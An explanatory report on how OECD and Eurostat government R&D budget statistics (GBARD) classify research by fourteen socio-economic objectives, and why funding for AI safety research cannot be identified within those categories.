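# Government R&D budget statistics by socio-economic objective and the place of AI safety research in them

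## What are government R&D budget statistics?

Government R&D budget statistics record how much money governments set aside for research and development (R&D) and for what purposes. National statistical offices compile the figures each year from public budgets. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union (EU), then publish them in comparable form. EU governments allocated about €130.2 billion for 2025 (Fabbri, 2026, *Research and development*).

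These tables do not show how much of this money goes to research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). For each country they have fourteen categories, such as health, energy and defence. Eurostat's *Comparison between NABS 2007 and NABS 1992* (2008) contains the full list with explanatory notes, and AI appears in neither the headings nor the notes. The nearest thing is the phrase "computer and information sciences", in a list of academic subjects. National reports do not provide the figure either. The quality report of Statistics Finland (2025) on its own budget figures has rows for three special topics (biotechnology, nanotechnology and security) but none for AI, and Finland has no separate figures even for those three.

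In this report, AI safety research means research intended to make AI systems reliable, controllable and secure, or to measure their dangers. This is a working definition, because no official statistical one exists. A different definition, such as one that excluded security against hackers or included research on biased hiring software, would cover a different amount of funding.

### What the figures count

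Statistical offices define and measure research using the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). It defines R&D as creative and systematic work done to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of existing knowledge. The manual is named after the Italian town where the OECD met national experts in June 1963. The 2015 edition is the seventh, and according to its foreword, countries outside the OECD now use it too.

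To count as R&D, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome and systematic, and its results must be transferable or reproducible. Routine work does not qualify, even when scientists do it. In one of the OECD's examples, ordinary blood tests for a medical check are not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug is. This distinction matters for AI safety because much of the work is testing. Running an established set of checks on another AI model looks much like the ordinary blood test, while developing a new way to detect a dangerous ability looks like research.

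Government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD) are the money for research in government budgets, counted from the funder's side. Older tables use the pre-2015 name, GBAORD. GBARD includes money for research by government laboratories, universities, companies, charities and organisations abroad. Finland, for instance, includes its membership fees for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Buildings and equipment count as well as salaries. The OECD recommends leaving out all tax relief, so a government that encouraged companies to study AI safety only through a tax credit would add nothing to its GBARD.

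Gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD) is the total spent on R&D performed in a country over a period, whoever paid for it. Statisticians compile it from surveys of the businesses, public bodies, universities and non-profit organisations that do the work, rather than from government budgets. Companies accounted for 73 per cent of GERD across the OECD area in 2024, according to the OECD (2026), so comparing GBARD with total GERD does little to show whether the two systems agree. The proper comparison is with the part of GERD that governments financed.

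A socio-economic objective is the purpose for which a government funds research. The fourteen categories are a list of such objectives, called the Nomenclature for the Analysis and Comparison of Scientific Programmes and Budgets (NABS). The list dates from 1969. Eurostat, which is responsible for it, has revised it several times, and the current version is NABS 2007.

General university funds (GUF) are hard to classify by purpose. In many countries the state gives universities block grants, which they can divide between teaching, research and other legitimate uses more or less as they like. GUF is the research part of these grants, and by convention it all goes into one category, general advancement of knowledge, whatever the research is about. The size of GUF is also partly a matter of judgement. In an OECD example, a government gives universities a block grant of 100, basing 30 on research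 criteria and 70 on student numbers and teaching costs. The universities are free to ignore that split, and they spend 40 on research in one year and 20 in another. The survey of universities will record 40 and then 20, while GBARD may record 30 in both years but should never record the full 100.

### Why there are two systems

For most purposes, the OECD recommends measuring government spending on research by surveying the organisations that carry it out. These surveys should be more accurate than budget data, because a laboratory knows what it spent and how much of that was R&D. A ministry knows only what it intended to provide, and it often passes the money to a research council that chooses the projects later.

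Surveys of those who carry out R&D have two weaknesses that budget statistics exist to make up for. The surveys take time, and researchers cannot necessarily connect the money they receive with a policy. A computer scientist knows which grant pays her doctoral students, but she may not know whether the government created the programme behind it to help manufacturers or to protect hospitals. Some countries do sort their survey results by socio-economic objective, but they then rely on the researcher's judgement, which can differ considerably from that of the ministry that paid.

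A government draws up its budget before anyone spends the money, and it can be expected to know what the money is for. The drawback is that GBARD measures intentions. According to Eurostat's *Government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD)* (2023), statisticians assign programmes to objectives by what the government intended when it committed the funds, not by what the projects turned out to contain.

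The OECD acknowledges that users often struggle to understand why the two totals differ. The table lists the main reasons and the deadlines for EU countries from Eurostat's *Information on data*.

| | GBARD | Government-financed part of GERD |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Funders, mainly from budget documents | Those who do the research, mainly in surveys |
| What the amount means | Money set aside | Money spent |
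| Who judges the purpose | The funder | The performer, where a country has this breakdown |
| Research done abroad | Included | Excluded |
| Local government money | Usually excluded | Included |
| Contractors' profits | Probably included | Excluded |
| First figures due | 6 months after the year ends | 10 months after |
| Final figures due | 12 months after | 18 months after |

GBARD and GERD can differ because of timing, even when both are counted correctly. Suppose a parliament votes money in 2025 for a new AI safety laboratory, which hires nobody until 2026. The allocation counts towards GBARD for 2025. The same money appears in GERD only once the laboratory starts spending it, and never appears there if the government cancels the plan.

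Eurostat aims to publish about a month after each deadline, so the first budget figures appear about seven months after the end of the year and the first survey figures about eleven months after. This gives the budget figures a useful but modest lead of four months. Some national offices publish much sooner. Finland releases its first figures at the end of February of the budget year itself, and Statistics Finland's *Government R&D funding in the state budget 2026* puts that year's appropriations at €3,121.6 million.

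GBARD's speed advantage nearly disappears across the OECD as a whole. The OECD reported that only nine member countries had submitted official, comparable budget figures for 2025 by March 2026. It plans to publish its full analysis of those budgets in March 2027, the same month as the first official figures on what countries actually spent on R&D in 2025. Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer GBARD for comparing many countries, and the better reason is that it records the funder's purpose.

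### From a budget vote to a published table

The OECD divides the budget process into seven stages: early forecasts, ministries' requests, the government's proposal, parliament's first vote, the final vote with any additions made during the year, commitments, and payments. It suggests that countries take their preliminary figures for government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD) from the first vote and their final figures from the last one. It advises against using commitments or payments, although some countries have no choice. Because budget procedures differ so much, the OECD does not insist on one concept of spending, but it asks each country to keep using the same one.

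Next, statisticians have to find the research in the budget. A few lines are labelled as R&D, but many others fund research along with something else, and for those the statisticians estimate what share to count. In Finland, for example, statisticians read the budget text and send a questionnaire to the 47 bodies that receive research money, all of which reply. The statisticians then check the answers against the budget and against earlier years.

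Compilers must also avoid counting the same money twice. In an OECD example, a public institute has a budget of 10 million, of which 3 million is contract research for outside clients. Only 7 million belongs in GBARD, because the other 3 million is already in the clients' budgets.

Statisticians then assign each amount a socio-economic objective. Statistics Finland does this from the funder's point of view, classifying whole institutions rather than individual programmes or projects. It reports no difficulties in doing so, which is reassuring for most users but less so for someone looking for a small AI safety programme inside a large agency, because the office can classify the agency without examining the programme.

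According to the OECD, the national office sends its totals to a data collection that the OECD and Eurostat run jointly. EU countries are legally required to take part. Eurostat receives figures directly from its member states and several neighbouring countries, and copies those for the United States, Japan and South Korea from the OECD. The OECD publishes selected results twice a year among its main science and technology indicators, and keeps a separate database of the methods each country uses.

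Government R&D budget statistics give an amount for each country, year and category, such as €131.0 million for energy in Finland in 2023. An entry does not show which budget lines went into the amount or which projects the money later paid for. Revisions between the preliminary and final versions can be small. For 2023, Finland changed only one of its fourteen amounts, by €3 million. The version of these statistics described in OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* goes back to 1981 and gives amounts in national currency and in dollars, with and without adjustment for inflation.

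People use this classification mostly to learn about government priorities. Finnish ministries use it to follow their own research policy, and the European Commission and the OECD use it to compare countries. In March 2026 the OECD reported that government research budgets across its area fell by 4.1 per cent in real terms in 2024, with money for energy and the environment falling by 8.0 per cent and defence growing by 1.2 per cent. Public finance specialists look at the total instead, and OECD's *Research and development* charts it alongside GERD and tax relief to follow government support over time. The fourteen categories can show whether a government favours defence over energy, but they are too broad to show how much it spends on one kind of computer science.

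### Purpose and field

Statisticians classify research by subject and, separately, by purpose. If an agriculture ministry pays a team of chemists to develop an edible coating that keeps apples fresh, the subject is chemistry and the purpose is agriculture. If a health ministry pays the same team to make a similar coating for pills, the subject is still chemistry, but the purpose is now health. The budget tables sort funding by purpose, so the team's money moves from one category to another.

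Statisticians call a project's subject its field of R&D. The OECD sorts projects into fields by the knowledge they draw on, the things they study, the methods they use and, for some fields, the area of application. Its six broad fields, which include natural sciences, social sciences, and engineering and technology, are each divided into narrower ones. Most technical AI research would presumably go under computer and information sciences, a field within natural sciences, mixed in with the rest of computing.

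GBARD is classified by purpose. It is broken down by field of research only within the two categories for the general advancement of knowledge, where the OECD recommends using the six broad fields. This puts computing in the same field as mathematics, physics and biology, so someone looking for AI can't separate it out by field.

AI is much like chemistry in the coating example. People study it as a subject and apply it as a method, and a government can fund it in pursuit of almost any of the fourteen objectives. Safety is closer to a purpose, since a ministry could fund research in order to make AI systems safe. But NABS does not list AI safety as an objective, so statisticians have to report such a programme under another one.

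## Which of the fourteen categories could contain AI research?

Any of the fourteen categories could contain AI research, since AI can be used for almost every purpose they cover. The table gives each category's official name and an invented example of an AI project that would fit it.

| No. | Category | AI research that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploration and exploitation of the Earth | Weather forecasting with AI models |
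| 2 | Environment | Sensors that learn to recognise pollutants |
| 3 | Exploration and exploitation of space | Automatic navigation for civil spacecraft |
| 4 | Transport, telecommunication and other infrastructures | Driverless trains |
| 5 | Energy | Software that balances an electricity grid |
| 6 | Industrial production and technology | Robots for car factories |
| 7 | Health | Programs that read medical scans |
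| 8 | Agriculture | Machines that recognise and pick ripe fruit |
| 9 | Education | Tutoring software for schools |
| 10 | Culture, recreation, religion and mass media | The effect of AI-written news on readers |
| 11 | Political and social systems, structures and processes | The effect of AI on unemployment |
| 12 | General advancement of knowledge: R&D financed from general university funds (GUF) | A professor's own AI research, paid for from the university's block grant |
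| 13 | General advancement of knowledge: R&D financed from other sources than GUF | A research council grant for a theory of how neural networks learn |
| 14 | Defence | Military drones that choose their own route |

Safety research can follow the same pattern as these ordinary uses of AI. If a transport ministry funds a study of how to stop a driverless train from misreading signals, the purpose is still better transport, so the money belongs in category 4, along with the money for developing the train.

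Some countries use a different classification for their own research budgets. The OECD asks them to convert their figures to the fourteen categories before reporting them, so even a country with a separate heading for AI would have to divide that spending among the categories.

### Categories named for a purpose

Eurostat defines each category in a short note. Most of the notes consist of a general description and a list of further topics, and more than half end with exclusions that refer to a different category. AI, software, robots and automation do not appear in any of them. Outside the academic subjects under categories 12 and 13, a statistician has to decide whether a piece of AI research serves one of the listed purposes.

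Eurostat's note on category 4 includes telecommunication systems, but the rest of it is about transport, buildings, land use, civil engineering and water supply. The corresponding category in the 1992 list was called "infrastructure and general planning of land-use". Research on using AI to manage traffic in a phone network would fit category 4, but research on a language model would not, even if all its users reached it through that network. A government that built a computing centre for AI researchers might cite the words "other infrastructures" in the category's title, but none of Eurostat's examples is a computing facility.

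AI research that a government funds for economic reasons fits better in category 6, industrial production and technology. The category's note includes research on "increasing economic efficiency and competitiveness", a common reason for governments to support a new technology. The note also includes all manufactures with codes 10 to 33 in NACE, the EU's classification of economic activities.

Those codes cover the manufacture of physical goods and the repair of machinery. Computers and electronic components have code 26, so research on better AI chips is inside the range. Software is outside it, because NACE puts software publishing under code 58, programming under 62, and data processing and web hosting under 63.

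Category 6 could still include software, because the manufactures are only one item in a list of further topics and the item on competitiveness is not limited to manufacturing. The previous version of the classification, from 1992, also supports a broad reading. It had a heading for software development, 7.6.3, under electronic and related industries. The full 1992 list is in the Czech Statistical Office's *Government Budget Appropriations or Outlays for R&D by Socio-Economic Objectives (GBAORD)*, and the same heading is in the copy of Eurostat's codes in the European Environment Agency's *Nomenclature for the analysis and comparison of scientific programmes and budgets* (2015).

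Eurostat published a table for converting the 1992 headings into the 2007 ones. The table does not list software development separately, but it moves all of electronic and related industries, the 1992 heading that included software, into category 6, under manufacturing. On that reading, research on software belongs in category 6, although NACE does not treat software as a manufactured product. A statistician who knew only the 2007 notes would miss this argument and would have to rely on the one about competitiveness.

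Category 6 also excludes industrial products that form an integral part of another objective, such as defence, space, energy or agriculture. The mechanisation of farming belongs in category 8 and the food industry in category 6, so the category for a fruit-sorting robot could depend on whether it is used in an orchard or a cannery. Driverless cars are harder to place because motor vehicles are manufactured goods, which suggests category 6, but transport systems are in category 4.

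Health, category 7, is broad enough for most medical AI. Eurostat's note covers prevention, treatment, hospital care, the monitoring of public health, and public health legislation and regulations. Research on how a regulator should test diagnostic software could fall under regulations. An exclusion in the note on category 11 also places the prevention of industrial accidents under health. A government could therefore reasonably report research on keeping factory robots from injuring workers as health research, even if engineers did all the work.

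Much research on governing AI and on its social effects fits naturally in category 11, political and social systems. Under it, Eurostat lists public administration, economic policy, social change, social conflicts and the social aspects of the organisation of work. It also lists studies of discrimination, within gender-related research, and the protection of groups such as consumers and the unemployed. Studies of whether hiring software disadvantages women or how AI changes office work would fit well.

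The note on category 11 comes closer than any other to treating new technology as a source of danger. Its final item covers social assistance after "sudden changes (natural, technological or social)". This would include research on how to support people who lost their jobs to AI within a few months, but it is a poor match for research on preventing an AI system from causing harm, because the item is about helping people after a change has occurred.

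Culture and mass media, category 10, could include research on AI-generated news and entertainment. Eurostat places the media, publishing, libraries and the mastery of language in this category. Technical work is unlikely to belong there, because the general description is about the effects of cultural activities on life in society. A study of whether people can recognise a fake video would fit more easily than the development of a program to detect one.

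NABS includes protection from particular dangers among its research purposes. Category 2 covers natural hazards, noise and radioactive pollution, and category 7 covers infectious diseases. The problem for AI safety is that Eurostat wrote the current notes in the 2000s and listed dangers that governments already had ministries and programmes for.

### AI research without a specific purpose

The OECD defines category 13 as money that a government earmarks for R&D, from sources other than general university funds, but that statisticians cannot attribute to an objective. In the 1992 list, the corresponding category was called "non-oriented research", perhaps a clearer name. Research on AI for its own sake tends to fall here. For example, if a research council pays mathematicians to work out why large neural networks generalise to new examples, with no particular application in mind, no purpose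 from categories 1 to 11 applies.

Some basic research has a purpose and belongs outside "general advancement of knowledge", even though that name seems to describe basic research. If a health ministry funded basic work on how AI models represent proteins because it hoped for new drugs, the work would count as health research. Conversely, a grant for building a practical tool could go into category 13 if the government had not indicated what the tool was for.

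Eurostat divides category 13 into six academic fields, which contain the clearest references to subjects that AI researchers study. Natural sciences (13.1) include computer and information sciences. Engineering sciences (13.2) include information engineering, along with electrical and electronic engineering. Social sciences (13.5) include psychology, economics, law and political science, and humanities (13.6) include philosophy and ethics.

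A single AI safety centre could therefore receive money under four subdivisions of category 13. Suppose a science ministry, aiming only to advance knowledge, gives it separate grants for detecting deception in language models, designing more secure chips, studying legal liability and examining the moral status of machines. These grants would probably fall under natural sciences, engineering, social sciences and humanities respectively. Someone who looked only at natural sciences would miss three of the four.

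Eurostat defines subdivision 13.1 as research in the natural sciences funded from sources other than GUF. On its own, that definition would include a defence ministry's grant to a computer scientist for a missile guidance program. The OECD excludes such a grant by limiting category 13 to research to which no specific objective applies. The subdivisions sort only what is already in category 13, and a project does not belong there just because its subject is computing.

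Category 12 has the same six subdivisions, but spending is assigned to it by funding source. The OECD adopted this convention because suitable data on the purposes of the research were hard to obtain and countries' figures would otherwise be difficult to compare. If a university team spent its block grant on making hospital software safer, the money would still count in category 12, under the team's field.

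The OECD recommends the subdivisions in category 12 to keep it from becoming a large, uninformative item. They help a reader compare medicine with the humanities, but they do little to isolate AI research. The engineering subdivision is no better for this than natural sciences, because it groups information engineering with everything from civil engineering to nanotechnology.

### Defence

Category 14 covers research for military purposes. Research on AI that guides weapons clearly belongs there, as does research to make such AI reliable enough for soldiers to use. Here the funder can matter as well as the purpose. Eurostat includes basic, nuclear and space research that defence ministries finance, even when it has no immediate military use. In its manual, the OECD says only that the category "may" include such work.

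The difference matters for AI because defence ministries fund basic computer science. If a defence ministry and a science ministry each fund the same kind of work on the mathematics of neural networks, the first grant is classified as defence and the second as category 13 under Eurostat's rule. Under the OECD's wording, a country might have some freedom to report the defence ministry's grant elsewhere.

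When a defence ministry funds civil research on meteorology, telecommunications or health, both organisations count it under the category for that subject rather than under defence. If a defence ministry funded AI for civilian hospitals, they should therefore count the work under health.

The defence category has no subdivisions, so a country's figure is a single amount covering drones, submarines, body armour and computer science. A reader cannot tell from it whether a government funds any military AI research.

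### How computing lost its own headings

The classification once had a top-level category for computing. The Commission of the European Communities' *Public Financing of Research and Development in the Community Countries 1967-1971* (1972) used an early version with twelve goals, the ninth of which was the "Promotion of Computer Science and of Automation". In 1970, five countries allotted it 92.0 million units of account (a bookkeeping currency then worth about a dollar each), or 2.1 per cent of their research budgets. France provided 54.7 million, West Germany 34.4 million, and Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands about 3 million combined.

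This heading made changes in policy easy to see. Funding for computing roughly quadrupled between 1967 and 1971, and in 1971 it grew faster than funding for any other goal. West Germany's figure nearly doubled that year, partly because a second, larger four-year computing programme had begun and partly because parliament had cut the 1970 budget. The heading was incomplete, since research on computer science training counted under the social sciences and humanities.

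The experts who compiled these figures considered changing the list but decided it was too early, because much of the list's value lay in comparing one year with another. The list was nevertheless revised in 1975, and Eurostat published the first figures using the new version in May 1976. The new version had ten objectives and no separate one for computer science. Nuclear research, which had its own objective in 1970 and received 15.7 per cent of the money that year, became part of a wider objective for energy.

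The classification was revised again in 1983, and the 1992 version had thirteen main headings with much more detail below them. The Czech Statistical Office's copy has 102 subheadings, some of which divide further. Computing appeared in several places. There were headings for software development and for the manufacture of office machinery and data processing equipment. Mathematics and computer sciences had one subheading under research financed from general university funds (10.0) and another under non-oriented research (11.0).

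Eurostat removed most of this detail in 2007. It kept subdivisions only in categories 12 and 13, where it reduced the ten academic subjects to six fields. The table shows what happened to the 1992 headings most relevant to AI and its safety.

| 1992 heading | Place in the 2007 list |
|---|---|
| 2.5 Telecommunication systems | Category 4, in the notes |
| 5.3 Radioactive waste management | Category 5, without a mention in the notes |
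| 7.6 Electronic and related industries, including 7.6.3 Software development | Category 6, under manufacturing |
| 8.7 Social change, social processes and social conflicts | Category 11, in the notes |
| 10.0 Mathematics and computer sciences (university funds) | 12.1, with the other natural sciences |
| 11.0 Mathematics and computer sciences (non-oriented research) | 13.1, with the other natural sciences |
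| 12 Other civil research | Spread across categories 1 to 13 |
| 13 Defence | Category 14 |

The revision began in 2003 or 2004, after a survey of users. Eurostat said it wanted a simpler structure that reflected recent changes in national budgets, categories with more equal shares of the total, and closer links with other official classifications, including those for fields of science, economic activities, government functions and energy research. It produced the conversion table to maintain continuity. In the final version, Eurostat tried to balance what users wanted against what countries could supply.

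These aims were sensible for a general classification, but they worked against small subjects. A separate heading for computer science makes the list longer, and a heading that attracts little money makes the categories less equal. Closer links with the classification of fields did not produce a computer science heading either, because Eurostat adopted only the broad level above computer and information sciences.

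The loss is limited, however. The old subheadings for computer science also included mathematics, and they covered only university funds and non-oriented research, so AI for hospitals or weapons would have been counted elsewhere. Some countries may not have supplied figures for every subheading. At best, the 1992 list would have given a narrower total that included academic AI research, and a separate amount for software in industry.

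Radioactive waste management is a closer parallel to AI safety. The 1992 list had an entry for it, which included decommissioning, alongside entries for nuclear fission and nuclear fusion. Countries could therefore report spending on dealing with the dangers of nuclear power separately from spending on developing it. Since 2007 both have been counted under energy, and of these subjects the notes mention only fission and fusion. The notes on the environment still mention radioactive pollution, but that is a different purpose from managing the energy industry's waste.

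The revision also reassigned some category numbers, so figures from before and after it can't be matched by number alone. Category 12 was "other civil research" in 1992 and is now research from general university funds. Category 13 was defence and is now the general advancement of knowledge from other sources. In its description of space research, the OECD's 2015 manual still refers to defence by its old number, 13, although the manual's own list has defence as 14.

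Eurostat abolished "other civil research", the one category meant for civil projects that did not fit elsewhere. It also removed the "other research" lines at the end of most of the remaining categories. An unfamiliar kind of programme now has to go under the nearest existing purpose or, if none applies, into category 13. Category 13 is therefore a likely place for AI safety research that a government funds without tying it to a particular use of AI.

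## How is a programme assigned to a single category?

A statistician compiling GBARD has to decide whether a budget item is in scope, how much of it pays for R&D, what its primary objective is, and whether to classify it whole or in parts. The OECD sets out the rules in chapter 12 of the *Frascati Manual* but leaves much of the detail to national practice. Two countries can therefore follow the manual and still report similar AI programmes under different categories.

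### What is in scope

Only some of the ways a government can support a laboratory count towards GBARD. The table applies the OECD's rules to an imaginary private laboratory that works on AI safety.

| Support from the government | Does it count towards GBARD? |
|---|---|
| Research grant | Yes |
| Research contract | Yes, at full value, including the laboratory's profit |
| Tax credit | No |
| Purchase of shares in the laboratory | No |
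| Loan for research | Only the part the government expects to lose |
| Later cancellation of that loan | No |
| General grant that the laboratory may spend on research or anything else | No |
| Purchase of a finished product that took research to develop | No, unless the budget sets out the research part separately |

GBARD excludes share purchases because the government receives an asset in return for its money. For the same reason, if a ministry lends the laboratory 10 million and its budget allows for a loss of 2 million, GBARD should include only the 2 million.

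Countries do not always manage to apply these rules. Italy's national statistical institute, Istat (2025), reports that its figures may include both loans that companies will repay and loans that the state will write off. Its figure for 2017 also includes a sum connected with a tax credit for company research.

Payments abroad count if they go to a programme or organisation that is solely or mainly concerned with R&D. A country's general contribution to the EU budget does not count unless a defined part of it is designated for R&D. Money received from the EU is usually excluded too. Statistics Finland treats EU grants to research institutes as external funding, and Istat counts only the national share of projects that Italy and the EU jointly finance. If the EU paid 8 million towards an AI safety project in Milan and the Italian government paid 2 million, Italy would report 2 million.

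Public institutes raise a similar problem because many of them earn money from clients. Some governments include these earnings in the budget, on the grounds that an institute needs permission to spend them. The OECD calls this the gross approach and recommends a net approach, which leaves the earnings out. In its example, an institute has a budget of 10 million, including 3 million from contract research, and only 7 million counts.

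If another ministry paid the 3 million, the money is already in GBARD under that ministry's objective. If an AI company paid it to have its models studied, the money is not in GBARD, even though civil servants did the research. Money from a compulsory levy on AI companies could be included, because the OECD counts receipts from general levies with a status comparable to tax.

### How much of an item is R&D

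When a budget item pays for research and other things, the statistician multiplies it by an R&D coefficient, the share of the item that counts as R&D. For example, a hypothetical public institute receives 20 million a year to study AI systems, test new models and advise ministers. With a coefficient of 0.6, the institute adds 12 million to GBARD. If the statistician decided that more of the testing was routine and lowered the coefficient to 0.4, the figure would fall to 8 million, although the institute's work had not changed.

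The OECD lets countries set coefficients by institution, discipline or other criteria. It asks them to keep the coefficients as close as possible to what institutions report in R&D surveys, and to publish them so that others can check them. It also warns statisticians to look closely at items with labels such as "development contracts" or "purchase of prototypes", which may contain little research.

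In Austria, this work begins with a detailed table of research funding that accompanies the federal budget. Staff at Statistics Austria add items that the ministries have missed, delete lines that contain no R&D, and compile and check the coefficients (Statistics Austria, 2023). Every two years they also send the R&D survey results to the finance ministry, which helps keep the two sets of figures consistent.

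Coefficients can also become outdated. Italy estimates the research share of its university funding partly from the proportion of time academics spend on research, and Istat last revised the survey data behind this estimate in 2005. An old coefficient may still be roughly right for universities as a whole, but it would be unreliable for a subject that has grown as quickly as AI.

Administrative costs are a smaller complication. GBARD should in principle cover only the research, not the cost of inviting proposals, selecting among them and monitoring the funded projects. The OECD accepts that these costs are hard to separate at the budget stage and asks countries to indicate how large they are. A programme with a budget of 10 million, including half a million for administration, might therefore be reported as 9.5 million in one country and 10 million in another.

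Equipment can make a much larger difference in AI, where research often depends on expensive computers. The full cost of buying or building research equipment counts when the government budgets for it. Running costs, minus user fees, count every year. Depreciation and financing costs should be excluded to avoid counting the same equipment twice. If a government budgeted 50 million for a computing cluster that costs 6 million a year to run and earns 2 million a year in fees, GBARD would include 50 million once and 4 million for each year of operation. A single purchase like this can sharply raise a category's total for one year, so the OECD recommends listing capital spending separately where possible.

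### Choosing the primary objective

The OECD illustrates this choice with a project, funded entirely by the defence ministry, to develop fuel cells that will supply power to soldiers in remote, hostile places. The research involves engineering and energy generation, but its primary objective is defence. The project is therefore assigned to category 14, and none of its funding is counted under energy.

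The OECD prefers to classify programmes by purpose rather than content because purpose shows a government's priorities and because surveys of researchers are a poor way to identify that purpose.

Programmes often have more than one purpose. In another of the OECD's examples, a government finances an aircraft mainly for military reasons, but also to help its aerospace industry export and encourage spin-offs in civil aviation. The country can record all three purposes in its own system, but when it reports to international organisations, it has to put the whole amount under defence.

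This rule ensures that the categories add up to the total budget. If a country reported an aircraft programme of 100 million under both defence and industry, its categories would add up to 100 million more than its budget. However, the rule also leaves secondary purposes out of the international tables. A health ministry might spend 100 million on AI for hospitals and reserve 10 million of it for finding out how the software fails. If the statistician treated this as one programme, all 100 million would be counted as health research.

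The OECD allows countries to assign a secondary objective to every budget item, and suggests using these to test how much comparisons depend on the choice of primary objective. It warns that readers may forget that the same money then appears under two objectives. Secondary objectives may not identify AI safety research, because they come from the same list of fourteen. An AI safety programme could have defence as its primary objective and industry as its secondary one, and neither would show that it was about safety.

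In both of the OECD's examples, the government's main purpose is already clear, but budget documents do not always make it clear. If a government announced an AI safety programme to protect the public, support national security and help domestic companies win customers, a statistician could justify at least two categories, and chapter 12 has no rule for choosing between them. Istat relies on the available documents and on how the funder used its money in previous years. Past spending does not help classify a new programme, so the result may depend on which purpose an official emphasised in the budget text.

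### Whole agencies or single programmes

The OECD recommends classifying money at the level that most accurately reflects the funder's objective, when that is practical. Sometimes the only available figure is an agency's whole appropriation, the sum that parliament has voted to give it.

A hypothetical innovation agency illustrates how this can affect the figures. It receives 200 million and spends 120 million on energy technology, 70 million on manufacturing and 10 million on an AI safety programme meant to help software companies. The table shows three ways to classify the money.

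| Method | Category 5, energy | Category 6, industry |
|---|---|---|
| By the agency's main purpose | 200 million | 0 |
| By the purpose of each programme | 120 million | 80 million |
| By shares from a survey of researchers (here 55 and 45 per cent) | 110 million | 90 million |

The first method counts the AI safety programme as energy research because of a decision about the rest of the agency. The second method puts it in the category that matches its purpose, although that category's heading still has nothing to do with safety.

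All three methods are in use. Finland classifies whole institutions. Bulgaria classifies by the purpose of the programme or project, according to the National Statistical Institute's *Government budget allocations for R&D*. Italy classifies some money by institution and some by programme, and it divides the funding of public research organisations using shares from its annual survey of government research. Using survey shares gives more detail than Finland's method, but it relies on the researchers' own view of what their work is for, which budget statistics were supposed to replace with the funder's view.

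Statistics Iceland (2026) reports that it classifies individual projects, which is the finest level. However, its report is not very reliable. It defines its population as users of the budget of "the Republic of Croatia", and its fourteen amounts for 2023 add up to about 5.17 billion, but the stated total is 3.12 billion.

Research councils are also difficult to classify because they pass their money on. A national budget may show only one sum for a council, while the council's own accounts name the laboratories that received it. The OECD warns that figures become hard to compare when some countries search these accounts and others use only the sum in the budget. Only the countries that search the accounts would find a small AI safety programme.

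Classifying whole institutions also makes changes in funding harder to interpret. In Statistics Finland's *Government R&D funding in the state budget 2025*, funding for national defence research is around 93 per cent higher than in 2024. Some of the increase may have paid for work on making military AI reliable, but readers cannot tell this from a category built from whole institutions.

### University block grants

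General university funds are the exception to the rule about purpose, because the research part of a block grant always goes into category 12. In the OECD's earlier example, that part might be 30 out of a block grant of 100.

The convention applies to the type of grant, not the university. If an education ministry gave the same university a separate grant to study the safety of tutoring software, the statistician would classify that grant by its purpose, probably under education. A professor who used both kinds of funding for one experiment could have its cost split between two categories.

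This exception to the rule about purpose covers a large part of the total. In 2023, category 12 made up 31 per cent of GBARD in Finland and 40 per cent in Italy, and it was the largest of the fourteen categories in both countries.

### The same grant from five funders

A hypothetical team of computer scientists needs 10 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their plan is the same whoever pays. The table shows which category the money would be assigned to if each of five funders, in turn, paid the full amount.

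| Funder | Reason for paying | Category | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science council | To understand how AI systems acquire goals | 13, under natural sciences | The money is for research, but no specific objective applies |
| Industry ministry | To help software companies sell products that customers trust | 6, industrial production and technology | The purpose is competitiveness |
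| Defence ministry | To keep military AI under its operators' control | 14, defence | The purpose is military |
| Health agency | To stop hospital software from harming patients | 7, health | The purpose is to protect health |
| University, from its block grant | The university's own choice | 12, under natural sciences | The convention on block grants overrides the purpose |

Each of these classifications follows the rules, and the nature of the research determines only the field in categories 12 and 13. If the government moved the programme from the industry ministry to the health agency, the tables would show industrial research falling by 10 million and health research rising by the same amount, even though the team's work had not changed.

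The defence ministry's grant has the least certain category of the five. Under the rules for category 14 described earlier, it could belong in another category if the ministry were paying for basic science or wanted the results for civilian hospitals.

Unlike the rest, the university's 10 million is not a separate item in any budget. The statistician sees only the block grant and an estimate of how much of it is for research. If the university cancelled the alignment project and hired historians instead, the total for category 12 might not change. At most, a later survey might lead the statistician to move some of the money from natural sciences to humanities.

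If the industry and defence ministries paid 5 million each, the programme would be divided further. The statistician would presumably treat the payments as two budget items with different purposes, so neither category would contain the whole programme.

### How consistent countries are

In *An Analysis of the Classification of Government R&D Funding*, written for Canada's industry department in 2007, Holbrook and Wixted describe several of the OECD's objectives, including health and defence, as "department specific". For these objectives, the category largely reflects which ministry paid for the research.

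Holbrook and Wixted found the same tendency in the systems that the United States and the United Kingdom had developed for their own use. Many American agencies each had their entire research budget under a single heading. The British government put all £2.7 billion of its defence research for 2003-04 under "government services", and Holbrook and Wixted thought it odd that none of it was for increasing knowledge or developing technology. This evidence is old, and the British and American headings were not the OECD's, but it does show how easily a classification by purpose can turn into a list of departments.

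More recent figures suggest that category 13 in particular may mean different things in different countries. In 2023 it accounted for 28 per cent of GBARD in Finland but only 1 per cent in Italy. Some gap is reasonable because the two countries organise their research differently, but part of it could arise because Italy divides the budgets of its public research organisations among objectives, while Finland assigns each institution to a single objective. A grant for basic AI safety research might well fall into category 13 in Finland and another category in Italy.

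Istat says one difficulty is that the offices it surveys base their breakdowns on previous years' data. An agency that had mostly funded transport research could therefore keep reporting transport for some time after it began funding AI safety.

Individual categories can also be revised far more than the total. Between Italy's preliminary and final figures for 2023, the total rose by 0.7 per cent, while category 13 fell by 30 per cent and transport and telecommunication by 19 per cent. Parliament can move money during the year, so these revisions do not prove misclassification. Because revisions can be this large, a small change in one category is weak evidence of a change in policy.

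The effect of reporting on the results is clearer in Sweden. Statistics Sweden attributes a shift between objectives in 2023 mainly to a change in how the Swedish Energy Agency reported its research. Sweden also adopted a new method that year, based entirely on administrative data and survey coefficients. According to a note in CEIC's *Sweden Business Enterprise Investment on Research and Development*, the new method raised total GBARD by an estimated 1.46 billion kronor.

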